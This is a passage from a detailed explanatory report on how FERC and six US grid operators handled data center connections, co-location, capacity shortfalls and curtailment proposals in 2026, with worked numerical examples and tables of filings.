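Exelon and FirstEnergy also called the new services an undue preference for co-located loads, because other customers can install the same controls. FERC dismissed this objection as premature and outside the scope of the case, but added that loads with their own generators use the grid differently from flexible loads without them. The objection will be much weaker if FERC extends the services to flexible loads, as it has proposed.

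### A 400 MW plant two substations from a 400 MW data center

Now suppose the plant and the data center are two substations apart. Engineers who study them separately would treat the data center as 400 MW that the grid must bring in, and the plant as 400 MW that the grid must carry away. Each study could call for a stronger line to the rest of the region. If they study the two together, they can see that most of the plant's power will go to the data center.

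The net flows depend on what is running. This table ignores small losses:

| Situation | Net flow with the rest of the grid | What the grid must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Both run at 400 MW | None | Enough room on the lines between them, and small corrections from second to second |
| The plant trips and the data center keeps running | 400 MW in | Lines and spare generation for 400 MW, unless the data center cuts its demand |
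| The data center is off and the plant keeps running | 400 MW out | Lines and buyers for 400 MW, unless the plant cuts its output |

When the plant and the data center are both running, the engineers mainly need to check the local lines. The grid still supplies or absorbs some power, because the plant's output and the data center's demand never match perfectly.

When the plant trips, the data center's transmission service determines how much power it can draw from the grid. With ordinary network service, PJM must have planned for all 400 MW, so the joint study saves little on incoming lines. With a firm contract for 100 MW, the data center has to cut its consumption by 300 MW almost at once. Batteries can cover a short failure but not several weeks of maintenance. The developer could instead build five 100 MW units, so the data center could run at full power with one out of service.

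The third case can arise within seconds, as it did when data centers in Virginia switched to backup power in 2024 and 2026. A large gas plant usually needs minutes to reduce its output by 400 MW, so its power would flow to the grid until it did so or automatic equipment disconnected it. A promise to match the data center's hourly forecast does not prevent this, because hourly forecasts don't include faults.

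Most of the saving therefore comes from binding limits on the plant and the data center, not from proximity alone. Exelon and FirstEnergy conceded that equipment limiting a load's use of the grid might reduce the need for upgrades. FERC conceded that some upgrades have other causes, such as voltage or stability problems, so a limit on megawatts cannot avoid them all.

Leaving the nearby load out of the model can also be expensive. Eolian, an energy developer, told FERC that PJM's study of one of its projects did not reflect the nearby demand that the project could reasonably expect. Under the study, the project needed costly upgrades. It was cancelled, although Eolian said the project could have served that demand reliably. This is the developer's account, but the mistake is easy to make when different teams study load and generation.

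### SPP's faster process

SPP has a separate process for generators that serve one of its high impact large loads, called the High Impact Large Load Generation Assessment. The plant must meet two main conditions:

- It must be no more than two substations from the load.
- Its owner must identify the load it will serve, and it may use this connection only to serve that load.

SPP studies these requests one at a time, outside its ordinary process for generators. It checks whether the plant's output would require local upgrades, but not whether the grid can carry the power across the whole region, because the plant is not allowed to send it there. This makes the study simpler and explains both conditions. Power from a plant farther away would cross more lines that other customers use, and if the plant could sell freely, SPP would have to plan for the third case in the table, with 400 MW flowing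 out.

The service is interim and connects only the plant. The data center's supplier still needs transmission service to move power over the lines between the plant and the data center. At first, this may be SPP's conditional service.

Google, the cloud company Crusoe and the utility AEP were among those that urged FERC to model national rules on SPP's process, but FERC did not do so.

### What FERC asked of PJM and California

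In the PJM order, FERC preliminarily found PJM's tariff unlawful because it has no study process or connection service for a generator that commits to limiting its output while serving a nearby or co-located large load. FERC made the same preliminary finding in its order to California's operator. It was concerned that plants otherwise ready for construction would wait in the ordinary process and pay for upgrades they did not need.

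Neither operator has to copy SPP. FERC suggested three designs, which an operator could combine:

1. **Follow the load.** The plant matches its output to the hourly forecast of a nearby or co-located large load, under an interim service.
2. **Share an existing connection.** A new plant and a new data center connect behind the same point as an existing plant. Controls keep the total flowing out within the existing plant's limit.
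3. **Send nothing out.** A new plant and a new data center share a new connection, and controls prevent any power from flowing to the grid.

The second design can use studies and upgrades already completed for the existing plant. For instance, if that plant is allowed to send 1,000 MW to the grid, the developer could add a 400 MW plant and a 400 MW data center behind the same connection. If the data center shut down with both plants at full power, the controls would have to cut generation by 400 MW immediately. Constellation, which owns many existing plants and would benefit, had recommended this approach.

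FERC would let the second and third designs be permanent. A plant serving a data center a substation or two away would get only interim service until it obtained an ordinary connection. The distinction makes sense because that plant's power enters the transmission system, while a plant under the third design sends no power out.

FERC also asked PJM whether these plants could sell energy and other services in its markets, and whether they would count as capacity. The answers could matter a great deal to investors because, at the 70% utilization PJM assumes in its forecasts, a 400 MW data center would draw 280 MW on average, leaving 120 MW of a 400 MW plant idle unless the owner could sell it. But each sale would put power on the grid that the fast study had assumed would not be there.

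The transmission service that the data center would need is also unsettled, since connecting a generator does not include any. A co-located data center can reserve 0 MW of transmission service, but one two substations away uses transmission lines every hour, so a reservation of zero would be hard to justify. FERC left it to the operators to propose a suitable service. The developer of a data center at that distance may therefore gain more from opening earlier than from a lower transmission bill.

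The California order goes further than the PJM order because FERC had not dealt with co-location there before. CAISO's regional transmission charge excludes demand that a customer meets with its own on-site generation or storage. FERC preliminarily found this exclusion unlawful for the same reason it gave for PJM's netting rules, though it invited CAISO to defend an exception for smaller loads. It also questioned why CAISO appears to have no way to charge loads that have their own generation for regulation and black start.

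### Do these projects jump the queue?

A company that has waited years to connect a wind farm or gas plant could object that a newer project gets a faster study because it serves a data center, even though the waiting plant might serve the whole region rather than one company. The newer project could also use up the last spare capacity on a local line, leaving the next project to pay for an upgrade.

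The main reply is that a plant that may serve only one nearby load needs less from the grid than one that can sell across 13 states, so studying it faster is not necessarily undue discrimination. FERC has also approved other shortcuts. It lets some generators start under provisional service or use spare capacity in another plant's connection, and it has accepted faster processes for replacing retiring plants. PJM also has its own expedited track for generators.

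Other customers may also benefit, because a data center that brings its own power plant adds less to the shortage of generation than one that doesn't. AEP warned that prices could rise if data centers connect faster than new generation, and the state regulators in PJM's region said that faster studies encourage large loads to bring their own supply.

This reply is strongest for a plant that sends no power to the grid and weaker for one a substation or two away, which uses shared lines. Making that plant's service interim helps, because its owner must still obtain an ordinary connection before selling power across the region. If a project that applied earlier turns out to need the same line, the grid operator could also require the owner to pay for an upgrade, or could reduce the plant's output.

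## Is there enough generation, and may data centers that bring none be cut off first?

PJM expects to enter June 2027 without enough generation to meet its reliability standard. The other five grid operators reported having enough for now, although New York may fall short in the 2030s. PJM proposed that new data centers that bring no generation lose power before other customers. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, largely because states regulate retail customers.

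### Why a connection does not ensure supply

A transmission study shows whether the lines can carry 300 MW to a new data center, but not whether enough power plants will be running to supply it on the hottest afternoon of the year. Resource adequacy means having enough generation and demand reduction to meet the highest expected demand, with a reserve. PJM plans for a "1-in-10" standard, under which it should have to cut off customers for lack of supply only about once in ten years.

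In much of PJM's area, no one is required to build a power plant when a data center connects. Instead, PJM holds auctions in which generators commit to being available during a later June-to-May year. Electricity suppliers pay for this capacity roughly in proportion to their customers' peak demand. High prices are supposed to persuade companies to build plants, but a large power plant often takes longer to build than a data center.

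PJM also has no clear right to turn a data center away. Its independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM could refuse transmission service to large loads it could not serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026, finding that the monitor had not shown that PJM would violate any law or regulation without this authority, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

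FERC's proposals for faster studies could make the problem worse, because they would connect loads sooner without adding generation. In the June order, FERC wrote that it was "concerned with PJM's need to ensure adequate generation." It gave each operator 30 days to report how it would supply existing and new large loads. Asking for a report let FERC raise the subject without challenging the states' authority over which power plants they rely on.

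### The six reports of July 20

The table draws on Climate Solutions Law (2026), a law firm's blog that summarizes the reports. PJM's figures come from its last two capacity auctions.

| Operator | Supply outlook | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | 6,623 MW short for 2027–28 and 6,831 MW short for 2028–29 | A one-time purchase of new capacity, a faster track for new plants, and rules for cutting demand in a shortage |
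| SPP | A 17.1% reserve margin in its eastern area in summer 2026, with about 5,752 MW of excess capacity | Fast studies for 36 generation projects totaling 13.3 GW, and interruptible service since July 1 |
| MISO | Enough at present | A faster connection for plants that send nothing to the grid, and joint studies of large loads and their generation |
| NYISO | More than 1,800 MW short from 2033, with local gaps in New York City from 2031 | Faster studies for plants the region needs, with a filing around March 2027 |
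| CAISO | More than 2.5 GW above its standard | Finishing the plants and lines already planned |
| ISO-NE | Healthy reserves and little growth in large loads so far | A requirement that large loads bring new generation, with detailed rules in 2027 |

These outlooks cover different years, so the regions cannot be ranked exactly. SPP's surplus, for instance, is for a single summer. California's surplus would cover the 1.8 GW of data center growth forecast by 2030 but only about half of the 4.9 GW forecast by 2040.

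SPP argued that its existing rules were enough. NYISO was considering whether to make large loads responsible for the shortages they cause, but its forecast was preliminary.

ISO-NE proposed one of the strictest rules even though it had plenty of generation. It would also leave new large loads out of the calculation of how much capacity the region must buy, so that other customers don't pay for capacity to serve those loads. A region with few data centers can adopt such a rule without disrupting many projects, but it has less evidence that it needs one.

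PJM was reviewing 829 applications for new plants totaling about 212,000 MW, roughly 30 times its shortfall. But developers often withdraw such projects, and those that go ahead may take years to build.

PJM is also considering three options for larger changes to its market, described in its *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026). PJM could require long-term contracts to cover most demand, let areas choose their own reliability standards, or rely more on energy prices and less on capacity payments to finance plants. PJM expects to file a proposal in 2027, too late to add much generation before the first shortfall.

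### The latest capacity auction

PJM held its auction for 2028–29 between June 30 and July 7, 2026. It bought 138,318 MW at $325 per megawatt-day, the highest price its rules allowed, and still fell about 5% short of its requirement. According to PJM (2026), the region's installed supply had grown by 1,294 MW since the previous auction, but demand rose faster, so the shortfall grew too.

These results differ from PJM's outlook for the winter of 2026–27, which showed far more capacity than expected demand, partly because the auctions cover later years, when PJM expects more data centers. The auctions also count each plant at less than its full output, to allow for breakdowns, like those during Winter Storm Elliott, and other limits. A shortfall in the auction means that the risk of blackouts is higher than PJM's standard allows, not that blackouts are certain.

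The auction price comes to about $119,000 per megawatt a year, close to the $120,000 assumed in earlier examples. At that price, a supplier would owe roughly $36 million a year for a 300 MW data center. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $360 a year if its supplier passed on the cost in proportion to peak use.

Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 per megawatt-day, according to a Dow Jones simulation cited in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). At that price, the same household would pay about $610 a year, and the region's total bill would rise from $16.4 billion to nearly $30 billion.

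Only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades to existing plants cleared the auction. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, argues that the cap discourages companies from building. PJM said the cap and the accompanying price floor "do not solve the underlying supply-demand imbalance." But capacity prices had been at record levels for years without producing many new plants, and builders also have to wait for grid studies, permits and equipment. Removing the cap would raise bills immediately and might add little generation for several years. In April 2026, FERC let PJM keep price limits through the 2029–30 auction.

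### What PJM decided in January 2026

PJM's Board announced its response to the growth in large loads on January 16, 2026. It had four main parts:

- Data center companies could volunteer to bring new generation.
- PJM would create an expedited track for connecting large power plants.
- Large loads without enough new generation could connect, but PJM could curtail them in a shortage. The Board called this "connect and manage."
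- PJM would make a special purchase of capacity, known as the backstop.

On the same day, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 states in PJM's area issued a statement of principles. They urged PJM to reform its capacity market to keep it viable and protect consumers from excessive costs. PJM later cited the principles to support its plan to start the backstop purchase in September and its proposal to protect households from capacity price increases caused by data centers.

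The expedited track was the first of the new measures to win approval, which FERC (2026) granted on June 9. It is open to projects of at least 250 MW that can start within three years, and PJM will consider up to ten a year for two years, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*. If developers filled all 20 places and built every project, they would add at least 5,000 MW, nearly three-quarters of the 2028–29 shortfall, but many of the plants would start too late to help that year.

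Curtailment was much more contentious. PJM's members considered 11 proposals, but none won two-thirds support in an advisory vote on June 30. The Board went ahead anyway on July 27. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) gives the Board's main reasons: the shortfall was growing, and large loads could add up to 70 GW of demand by 2038.

### The backstop purchase

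PJM proposed the backstop on July 31 as a one-time purchase of new capacity, with longer contracts than its ordinary auctions offer. It set the initial target at about 6,800 MW, based on the 2028–29 shortfall. The average price could be as high as $555 per megawatt-day, almost exactly the price in the simulation of the ordinary auction without a cap. PJM would therefore pay new plants a price closer to the uncapped price, without paying it to every existing plant.

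At that maximum, 6,800 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year. If everyone in the region shared the cost in proportion to peak demand, a household using 3 kilowatts would pay about $28 a year. If only the suppliers whose data centers caused the shortage paid, most households elsewhere would pay nothing.

FERC was not satisfied with PJM's answer on who should pay. On September 29, it found the plan's core design, including the price cap, just and reasonable. But it suspended the plan until February 28, 2027, and began written proceedings on how to divide the cost. PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30 to October 21 and had to delay, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026).

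By early November, PJM had revised the plan but had not yet bought any capacity through the backstop. Lower forecasts of large loads had reduced the possible purchase to as little as 630 MW, according to a Jefferies estimate that Howland reported. At the maximum price, 630 MW would cost about $130 million a year.

The target may have fallen by more than the regional shortage did, because PJM's original plan also reduced it for new capacity already serving new loads and for utilities that met the conditions to opt out. Still, such a large drop shows the risk of signing long contracts based on uncertain forecasts. If PJM had bought 6,800 MW and the data centers had not arrived, someone would have had to pay for plants the region didn't need.

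### How PJM would have chosen which loads to curtail

PJM filed its curtailment plan on August 13 under the name Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It would have started on June 1, 2027, and worked roughly as follows:

1. **List the large loads.** Utilities and suppliers would report customers with a peak of 50 MW or more at one site to a central registry.
2. **Identify the new ones.** A load would count as new if it entered service after June 1, 2027. An expansion after that date would count if the site had not previously been a large load.
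3. **Subtract new capacity.** PJM would credit each new load with the new generation it had brought and any capacity allocated to it from the backstop. The remainder would be subject to curtailment.
4. **Set a limit for each utility's area.** PJM would add up the uncovered megawatts in each area. It would use the service only in years when new loads without capacity had contributed to a regional shortfall.
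5. **Call for a reduction.** If PJM expected too little supply to maintain its reserves, or a risk of spreading outages, it would tell utilities how many megawatts to cut. It would do this before calling on other customers' paid demand response.
6. **Choose the customers.** Each utility would decide which loads to reduce, following a plan approved by its state. A data center could reduce its computing or switch to backup generators.

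Suppose one utility's area has three new data centers. The first uses 300 MW and has brought 300 MW of new capacity. The second uses 400 MW and has brought 100 MW, while the third uses 200 MW and has brought none. PJM could ask the utility to cut up to 500 MW, which is the second data center's 300 MW of uncovered demand plus the third's 200 MW. If PJM needed a cut of only 250 MW, state rules would determine how the utility divided it. The utility might cut the second and third in proportion to their uncovered demand, or disconnect the third completely and take the other 50 MW from the second.

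PJM credits a plant only with the output it can rely on in a shortage, so a data center might have to bring more generating capacity than its own demand. If PJM counted a gas plant at 75% of its full output, for example, a 300 MW data center would need a 400 MW plant. The capacity also had to be new, last at least ten years, and clear one of PJM's auctions before it counted.

Google's October agreement with Constellation illustrates what PJM's plan would have counted as new generation. According to Gayed, Google signed a 20-year contract for 890 MW from upgrades at 11 nuclear units and a separate 15-year contract for 2,700 MW from existing plants. The upgrades would probably have qualified, but the existing output would not, because it adds nothing to the region's supply. About three-quarters of the deal's 3,590 MW therefore would not have protected Google's new data centers from curtailment.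 Even Google would have had to wait for the upgrades, the first of which is due by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032.

PJM also wanted to stop buying capacity for uncovered new loads starting with the 2029–30 auction, but only for growth beyond the forecast it used for 2028–29. This could keep new data centers from widening the shortage that other customers pay for, but it would not close the existing 6,831 MW gap.

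The states would decide whether a curtailed data center received compensation and which retail customers funded it. A developer could therefore know the federal conditions for a curtailment without knowing how its state would allocate the cuts or pay for them.

### What FERC accepted and refused

On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan. It refused the curtailment service, the rules on bringing new capacity, and the change to the capacity auctions. It accepted the registry and the definition of a large load, both of which PJM had told FERC did not depend on the rest of the plan. The registry took effect on October 12.

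PJM's accepted definition treats affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius as one site, which settles a question FERC left open in June. A company with two 45 MW buildings on neighboring plots therefore has a 90 MW large load. The registry should help PJM check demand forecasts, even though PJM can no longer use it to decide who may be curtailed first.

FERC's main objection was that the plan reached into retail service, which states regulate. In passages quoted by Gayed, FERC found that several provisions "appear to place obligations directly on eligible new large loads," most of which are retail customers, and objected that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." FERC would not approve such terms in a federal tariff.

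PJM had tried to avoid this problem by giving utilities and states the final choice. In its filing, PJM wrote that each utility "will determine which load to reduce." But elsewhere it described the service as a way of "calling for load reductions from those New Large Loads" that had not brought capacity. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. PJM could guarantee that new data centers were cut first only by requiring utilities to cut them, which would mean PJM was choosing among retail customers.

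PJM also compared its plan with SPP's interruptible service, which FERC had accepted in June. A supplier in SPP's area chooses that service to connect a data center before enough generation or transmission is available. But PJM would have applied its rule to every new large load without enough new capacity, whether or not its supplier had asked for interruptible service. FERC's wording suggests that PJM might do better with a rule that places the obligation on suppliers as transmission customers, as FERC proposed for other duties in June.

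FERC's second concern was that the plan appeared to be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The Federal Power Act allows a utility to treat customers differently if they differ in a relevant way, so PJM had argued that new large loads were a separate class because they were driving the shortage. PJM added that these loads could avoid curtailment by bringing new capacity.

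PJM could still file a different plan. The rejection also did not rule out every requirement to bring generation. Howland reported in November that some operators had included bring-your-own-capacity rules in their responses to the June orders.

### Should later customers take more of the risk?

Supporters of PJM's approach can argue that data centers are causing the shortage, since PJM's Board expected them to account for nearly all the growth in peak demand through 2030. Households did not decide to build them and usually have no backup power. Cutting 300 MW from one data center could keep the power on in about 100,000 homes, each using 3 kilowatts, during a heat wave, when losing air conditioning can be dangerous. Most large data centers have generators, and their owners can plan for an interruption more easily than a family can.

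PJM also presented its plan as a way to hold companies to the promise of new generation they made in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Under the plan, a data center that kept the promise would face curtailment only in the ordinary emergencies that can affect everyone.

The opposing argument is that an existing customer's demand strains the system as much as a new customer's. For example, two identical 300 MW data centers that bring no generation, one opened in May 2027 and the other in July 2027, would each need 300 MW in a shortage. PJM would have cut off the July data center before calling on other customers' demand response, while the May one kept running.

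PJM's rule on expansions could have made the difference larger. As worded, it would apparently not have counted a 200 MW addition to an existing 300 MW data center as a new large load, because the site was already large, but it would have counted a competitor's new 200 MW site. This would have favored established companies even though both projects added the same demand.

Power plant closures and slow connection studies that have delayed replacements also contributed to the problem, not just new customers. A developer that started work in 2025 might be unable to get a new plant by June 2027 at any price. The 50 MW threshold would also have included large factories, some of which cannot shut down as quickly or safely as a data center.

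A customer's connection date alone is therefore a weak reason to cut that customer off first. The case is stronger if the customer had a realistic chance to bring generation, or accepted interruptions in return for a lower bill or an earlier start. PJM's co-location services offer certain loads this kind of exchange, because customers on non-firm service do not pay for capacity. But a voluntary service protects households only if enough data centers choose it.

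If too few do, PJM still faces a shortage. It can call on paid demand response and take other emergency measures, but if those fail, it has to order utilities to disconnect customers. State regulators can approve plans that disconnect large data centers before homes, and FERC's decision leaves this choice largely to them, as SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes. In its August filing, PJM mentioned that Virginia's regulators were already planning workshops on the subject.

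State plans could avoid the jurisdictional problem, but they might not protect customers evenly. Virginia can decide whether a data center in Loudoun County loses power before nearby homes, but it cannot set that order for Ohio's utilities, even though data centers in both states draw on the same regional supply. A state might also hesitate to cut off its data centers first if a neighboring state promised them more reliable service.

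## What have the grid operators proposed in reply?

All six grid operators proposed tariff changes in November 2026 instead of defending the tariffs that FERC had questioned. PJM wants to study large loads and power plants together in a 12-month process, whereas FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for a load alone. MISO and SPP would make customers responsible for more of the upgrades they need. Four operators would automatically cut flexible loads when a price reached a set level.

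### A pause in all six cases

PJM and most of its transmission owners asked FERC for an abeyance (a temporary pause) on July 28, six days before the deadline. PJM argued that the June order overlapped with its unfinished case on co-location, so it needed time to work out the tariff changes together. East Kentucky Power Cooperative joined the owners' request even though FERC had left it out of the order.

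On August 3, the operator and two groups of transmission owners in New York made separate requests, and New England's operator and owners made a joint request. CAISO's *Motion for Abeyance* (2026), dated the same day, gave a similar reason: the operator needed time to develop its policies with interested parties.

FERC gave other parties until August 7 to respond. In its PJM order, FERC (2026) listed three supporters: Constellation, a coalition of industrial customers, and the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large companies that buy power. According to FERC (2026), the New England states supported their operator's request, and no one responded to the New York requests.

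FERC granted these requests on August 14, three days before the responses were due. The orders for PJM, New York and New England have the same terms:

- The whole case pauses for 90 days. Responses to the June order are due on November 16 and other parties' answers on December 16.
- A company that makes a section 205 filing on FERC's concerns by November 16 does not have to respond to the June order for now. The case then stays paused until FERC decides otherwise.
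- The filing should explain which changes resolve which of FERC's findings, if the company wants FERC to close all or part of the case.
- The proposed effective date should leave time to put the changes in place and should accommodate existing commercial arrangements.

Only a company that files a proposal is exempt from responding, so PJM's proposal would not excuse a transmission owner that neither joined it nor filed its own.

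The pause also has no end date once an operator has filed, although FERC warned in June against trying to go beyond 90 days. Refunds can cover at most 15 months from a date set in 2026, and that period keeps running while the cases are on hold.

FERC moved the response date to November 16 for five operators and November 20 for SPP, according to Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*. SPP's date is four days past the 90-day limit. No operator appears to have defended its tariff by the original August 17 deadline, though MISO proposed some of its changes later that month.

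### What they filed, and when FERC has to act

All six November filings are section 205 proposals, not answers to the June orders. Patel counted only five operators on November 19, probably because SPP filed the last part of its package that day. The table's filing dates and docket numbers come from Gayed. The last two columns are calculated from those dates, using the 21 days FERC normally allows for comments and the 60 days after which new terms can normally take effect.

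| Operator | Filed | Docket | Comments normally due | 60 days after filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO-NE | November 13 | ER27-484 | December 4 | January 12, 2027 |
| NYISO | November 16 | ER27-517 | December 7 | January 15 |
| MISO | November 16 | ER27-526 | December 7 | January 15 |
| PJM | November 16 | ER27-531 | December 7 | January 15 |
| CAISO | November 16 | ER27-532 | December 7 | January 15 |
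| SPP | November 18 and 19 | ER27-559, ER27-577 and ER27-578 | December 9 and 10 | January 17 and 18 |

FERC often allows more time for comments on complicated filings. An operator can also ask for a later effective date, which gives FERC longer to decide. FERC can accept the terms, reject them, or suspend them for up to five months, as it did with PJM's backstop purchase. If it does nothing, the terms take effect by law. If it asks the operator for more information, the 60 days usually start again when the operator replies.

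The December 16 date in the August orders applies to answers in the original cases, so opponents of a section 205 filing can't rely on it. An operator that made such a filing has given them nothing to answer in those cases. A consumer advocate who objects to PJM's proposal, for example, has to comment in the new docket, probably by December 7.

### PJM's one-year study

Transmission owners currently study most large loads in PJM's area, while PJM studies new power plants and some requests for transmission service in a separate queue. Under the proposed Fast Energization Process, PJM would study generator connections and transmission service for large loads together in a 12-month cycle. Gayed reports that this is roughly twice as fast as the current process.

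Suppose one cycle includes a 900 MW gas plant and three 300 MW data centers in the same area. A joint study might show that only the local lines need strengthening, because the data centers can use nearly all of the plant's power.

However, the joint study is more vulnerable to withdrawals. If two of the data centers dropped out, up to 600 MW would have to flow elsewhere, and a new line to the rest of the region might be needed after all. If the plant dropped out, the grid would have to bring in 900 MW. PJM therefore needs firm commitments from both plant and data center developers, or its engineers could spend much of the year redoing studies.

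PJM's twelve months is four to six times as long as FERC suggested in June. But that suggestion was preliminary, and section 205 requires PJM to show that its own process is just and reasonable, not that it matches FERC's. PJM can also argue that FERC meant a study of the load alone. A developer who is bringing a power plant needs studies of both the load and the plant, and could have both results in a year instead of about two.

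This argument is weaker for a data center that doesn't bring its own power plant. Its developer could wait nine or ten months longer than under FERC's target. FERC also wanted suppliers to be able to apply at any time, but processes that run in cycles usually accept applications only during set windows. If PJM started one cycle a year, a supplier that just missed the window could wait almost two years for its results.

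A long study does not always delay a data center's opening, because the developer can build during the study. But Gayed estimates that a very large data center takes only 12 to 18 months to build, so a 12-month study could last for most of the construction. The developer would also have to start building before knowing which upgrades the site needed or how long they would take.

Requests already under way could also face delays. Silver Run Electric, one of PJM's smaller transmission owners, told FERC it expected to propose an implementation period that would minimize disruption to existing commercial arrangements. But a project halfway through a transmission owner's study might not be "nearing completion," as FERC's June test for protection requires. If PJM moved that project into the first joint cycle, the developer could lose most of a year.

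**Flexible service.** PJM would open the three services designed for co-located loads to any qualifying large load, as FERC had wanted. Customers on the new services would have to cut their demand within five minutes of being told to. A 500 MW site on interim service could have to shed 100 MW a minute, five times SPP's normal ramp limit. Some factories could not react that fast, though batteries can.

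According to Gayed, PJM would suspend a customer for 120 days after one missed instruction and end the service after two. This is stricter than the June terms for co-located loads, which imposed no suspension for a first missed instruction.

These services would be voluntary, which makes this plan easier to defend than the curtailment plan FERC rejected in October. It also means PJM cannot count on them to solve its generation shortage, since developers may prefer to wait for firm power.

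PJM would let a customer subtract up to 50 MW of behind-the-meter generation from its billed demand, the same limit FERC set in the co-location case.

PJM cannot write all the cost protections because only its transmission owners have the right to propose changes to regional transmission rates. In their July request, the owners said they would file a model cost recovery agreement, rates for the new services, and any financial penalties for customers that exceed their limits. They were still considering whether a public record of upgrade costs would require changes to their local planning procedures. Households' protection from the cost of an unbuilt data center therefore depends mainly on what the owners propose, rather than on the new study process.

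PJM made a separate filing on the same day, in docket ER27-522, to require large computing sites to ride through voltage and frequency disturbances.

### MISO's two-part reply

MISO first proposed operating requirements, which it called part of its response to FERC. It proposed them in late August and asked for them to take effect on December 4, Utility Dive reports. MISO told FERC that demand in its region had grown by about 0.5% a year between 2009 and 2024 and would grow by 1% to 2% a year through 2044, faster at first. At 2% a year, demand would be almost 50% higher after 20 years.

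MISO defines a large load as one above 50 MW (the news report gives "50 GW" by mistake) and a "computational load" as a large load with at least 25 MW of servers, storage and networking equipment. Suppliers would have to provide basic data, models, and real-time and day-ahead forecasts for every large load. Only computational loads would have to have fast monitoring equipment, stay within ramping limits, and meet standards for riding through disturbances.

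A 60 MW steel mill would therefore have to forecast its demand but would be exempt from the rules designed for data centers. A 60 MW data center with 40 MW of servers would have to meet every requirement. The distinction is sensible because the sites that dropped off PJM's grid together in 2024 and 2026 were data centers. But a 45 MW data center would be exempt from all the requirements, even if nearly all of its power went to computers.

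MISO's ramp limits apply when a site moves from one steady level of demand to another, so they might not cover a training job whose demand rises and falls every few seconds. The proposal also exempts existing arrangements and those nearly complete, so it would do little about data centers already on the grid.

The November filing covers what customers would pay. MISO proposed a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee, and customers would have to pay for the upgrades they need even if they never build the site. Gayed argues that terms like these will price out speculative requests. His newsletter also recommends shares in a maker of gas turbines and grid equipment, and he presents the filings as good news for that company.

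Like SPP's deposits, the fee alone is unlikely to have that effect, since a developer that applied at five sites would pay only $1.25 million. The obligation to pay for upgrades is much larger. The 500 MW site in the earlier example needed upgrades costing $48 million a year, which implies an investment of about $400 million if the owner collected 12% of it each year. A developer would hesitate to accept that liability for a site it might abandon. But if the obligation began only when the customer signed an agreement after the study, speculative applicants could still take up engineers' time and then withdraw.

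Howland (2026) reports in *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO’s large load-generation study plan* that states and clean energy groups opposed MISO's plan for a separate 120-day study for loads that come with new generation in the same zone. They said it lacked protections for ratepayers and favored utilities that own power plants over independent power producers.

The second objection has some merit. A utility that sells power to a data center and also builds power plants can match the two itself. An independent producer has to find a large load in the same zone and usually has to reach an agreement with the utility that serves it. MISO could reply that any developer may use the process if it finds a partner, but finding one will be harder in states where only the utility can sell to retail customers.

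### SPP's limit on shared upgrade costs

SPP had fewer gaps to fill than the other grid operators. FERC had accepted its large-load and generation studies in January (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) and its interruptible service by early June (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). In July, SPP argued that its rules already dealt adequately with the supply of generation. A developer would naturally start with SPP's existing definition of a large load and its 90-day study.

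SPP's most important new term concerns costs. The region would pay for upgrades only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The two limits are equal at 50 MW, which is also the threshold for a large load connected above 69 kV. The limit for all of those loads is therefore $25 million, whatever their size:

| Load | $500,000 per MW | Most the region would pay |
|---|---|---|
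| 20 MW on a 69 kV line | $10 million | $10 million |
| 50 MW | $25 million | $25 million |
| 300 MW | $150 million | $25 million |
| 500 MW | $250 million | $25 million |

If a 500 MW data center needed $400 million of upgrades, the customer would presumably have to pay $375 million of that, or 2.5% of the cost of a $15 billion site. If the customer had already paid its part and the data center never opened, the region would be left with the other $25 million, or about $3 million a year at the same 12%. This would protect other customers much better than a minimum payment based only on megawatts.

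A developer could challenge the limit as "and" pricing. Its supplier could have to pay both $375 million for upgrades and the full shared rate for using the grid, and FERC's policy normally prohibits charging both. SPP could reduce that problem by crediting one payment against the other. Otherwise, FERC would have to decide whether to make an exception. If it did, PJM's consumer advocates and FirstEnergy would probably cite the exception in support of their own plan.

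### New York's change of system

NYISO began discussing large loads with its members in February, four months before FERC's order. In its request for an abeyance, it argued that the task was harder in New York because the state has long had its own rules for connecting loads and uses a "financial transmission reservation model." Customers there pay a price for moving power, which rises when lines are crowded, rather than reserving room on the grid as customers do elsewhere. They can buy contracts that protect them against that price.

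A contract for a fixed 100 MW of transmission has no direct equivalent in this system. NYISO nevertheless planned separate firm and non-firm services for suppliers of large loads. It also planned to do the following:

- replace its existing procedure for connecting loads, in which a study takes about nine months, with a new study process for large loads;
- set operating requirements for large loads;
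- write rules for co-located loads and end its Behind-the-Meter Net Generation program, in which sites with their own generators can sell surplus power;
- study plants that serve co-located or nearby large loads.

Ending the program could affect companies that built generators to take part in it, so they will look closely at the effective date and any transition.

New York's six main utilities would handle much of the cost protection. They told FERC that they would work with state regulators and include the state's decisions on how to divide costs in a model cost recovery agreement, the tariff, or both. This could avoid a conflict between federal and state rules, but the agreement may not be complete until the state has made those decisions. The utilities said they might file separately from NYISO but gave no date.

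To file, NYISO needed approval from its Management Committee on October 28 and then from its Board. It filed on schedule, which suggests that it won both approvals. PJM's members were due to vote on the same day as NYISO's committee, but their vote was only advisory.

### New England's early filing

ISO-NE was the first of the six grid operators to file in November, though it had perhaps the best case for leaving its tariff alone. Few large loads had applied there, and FERC had conceded that its concerns might be less urgent in that region.

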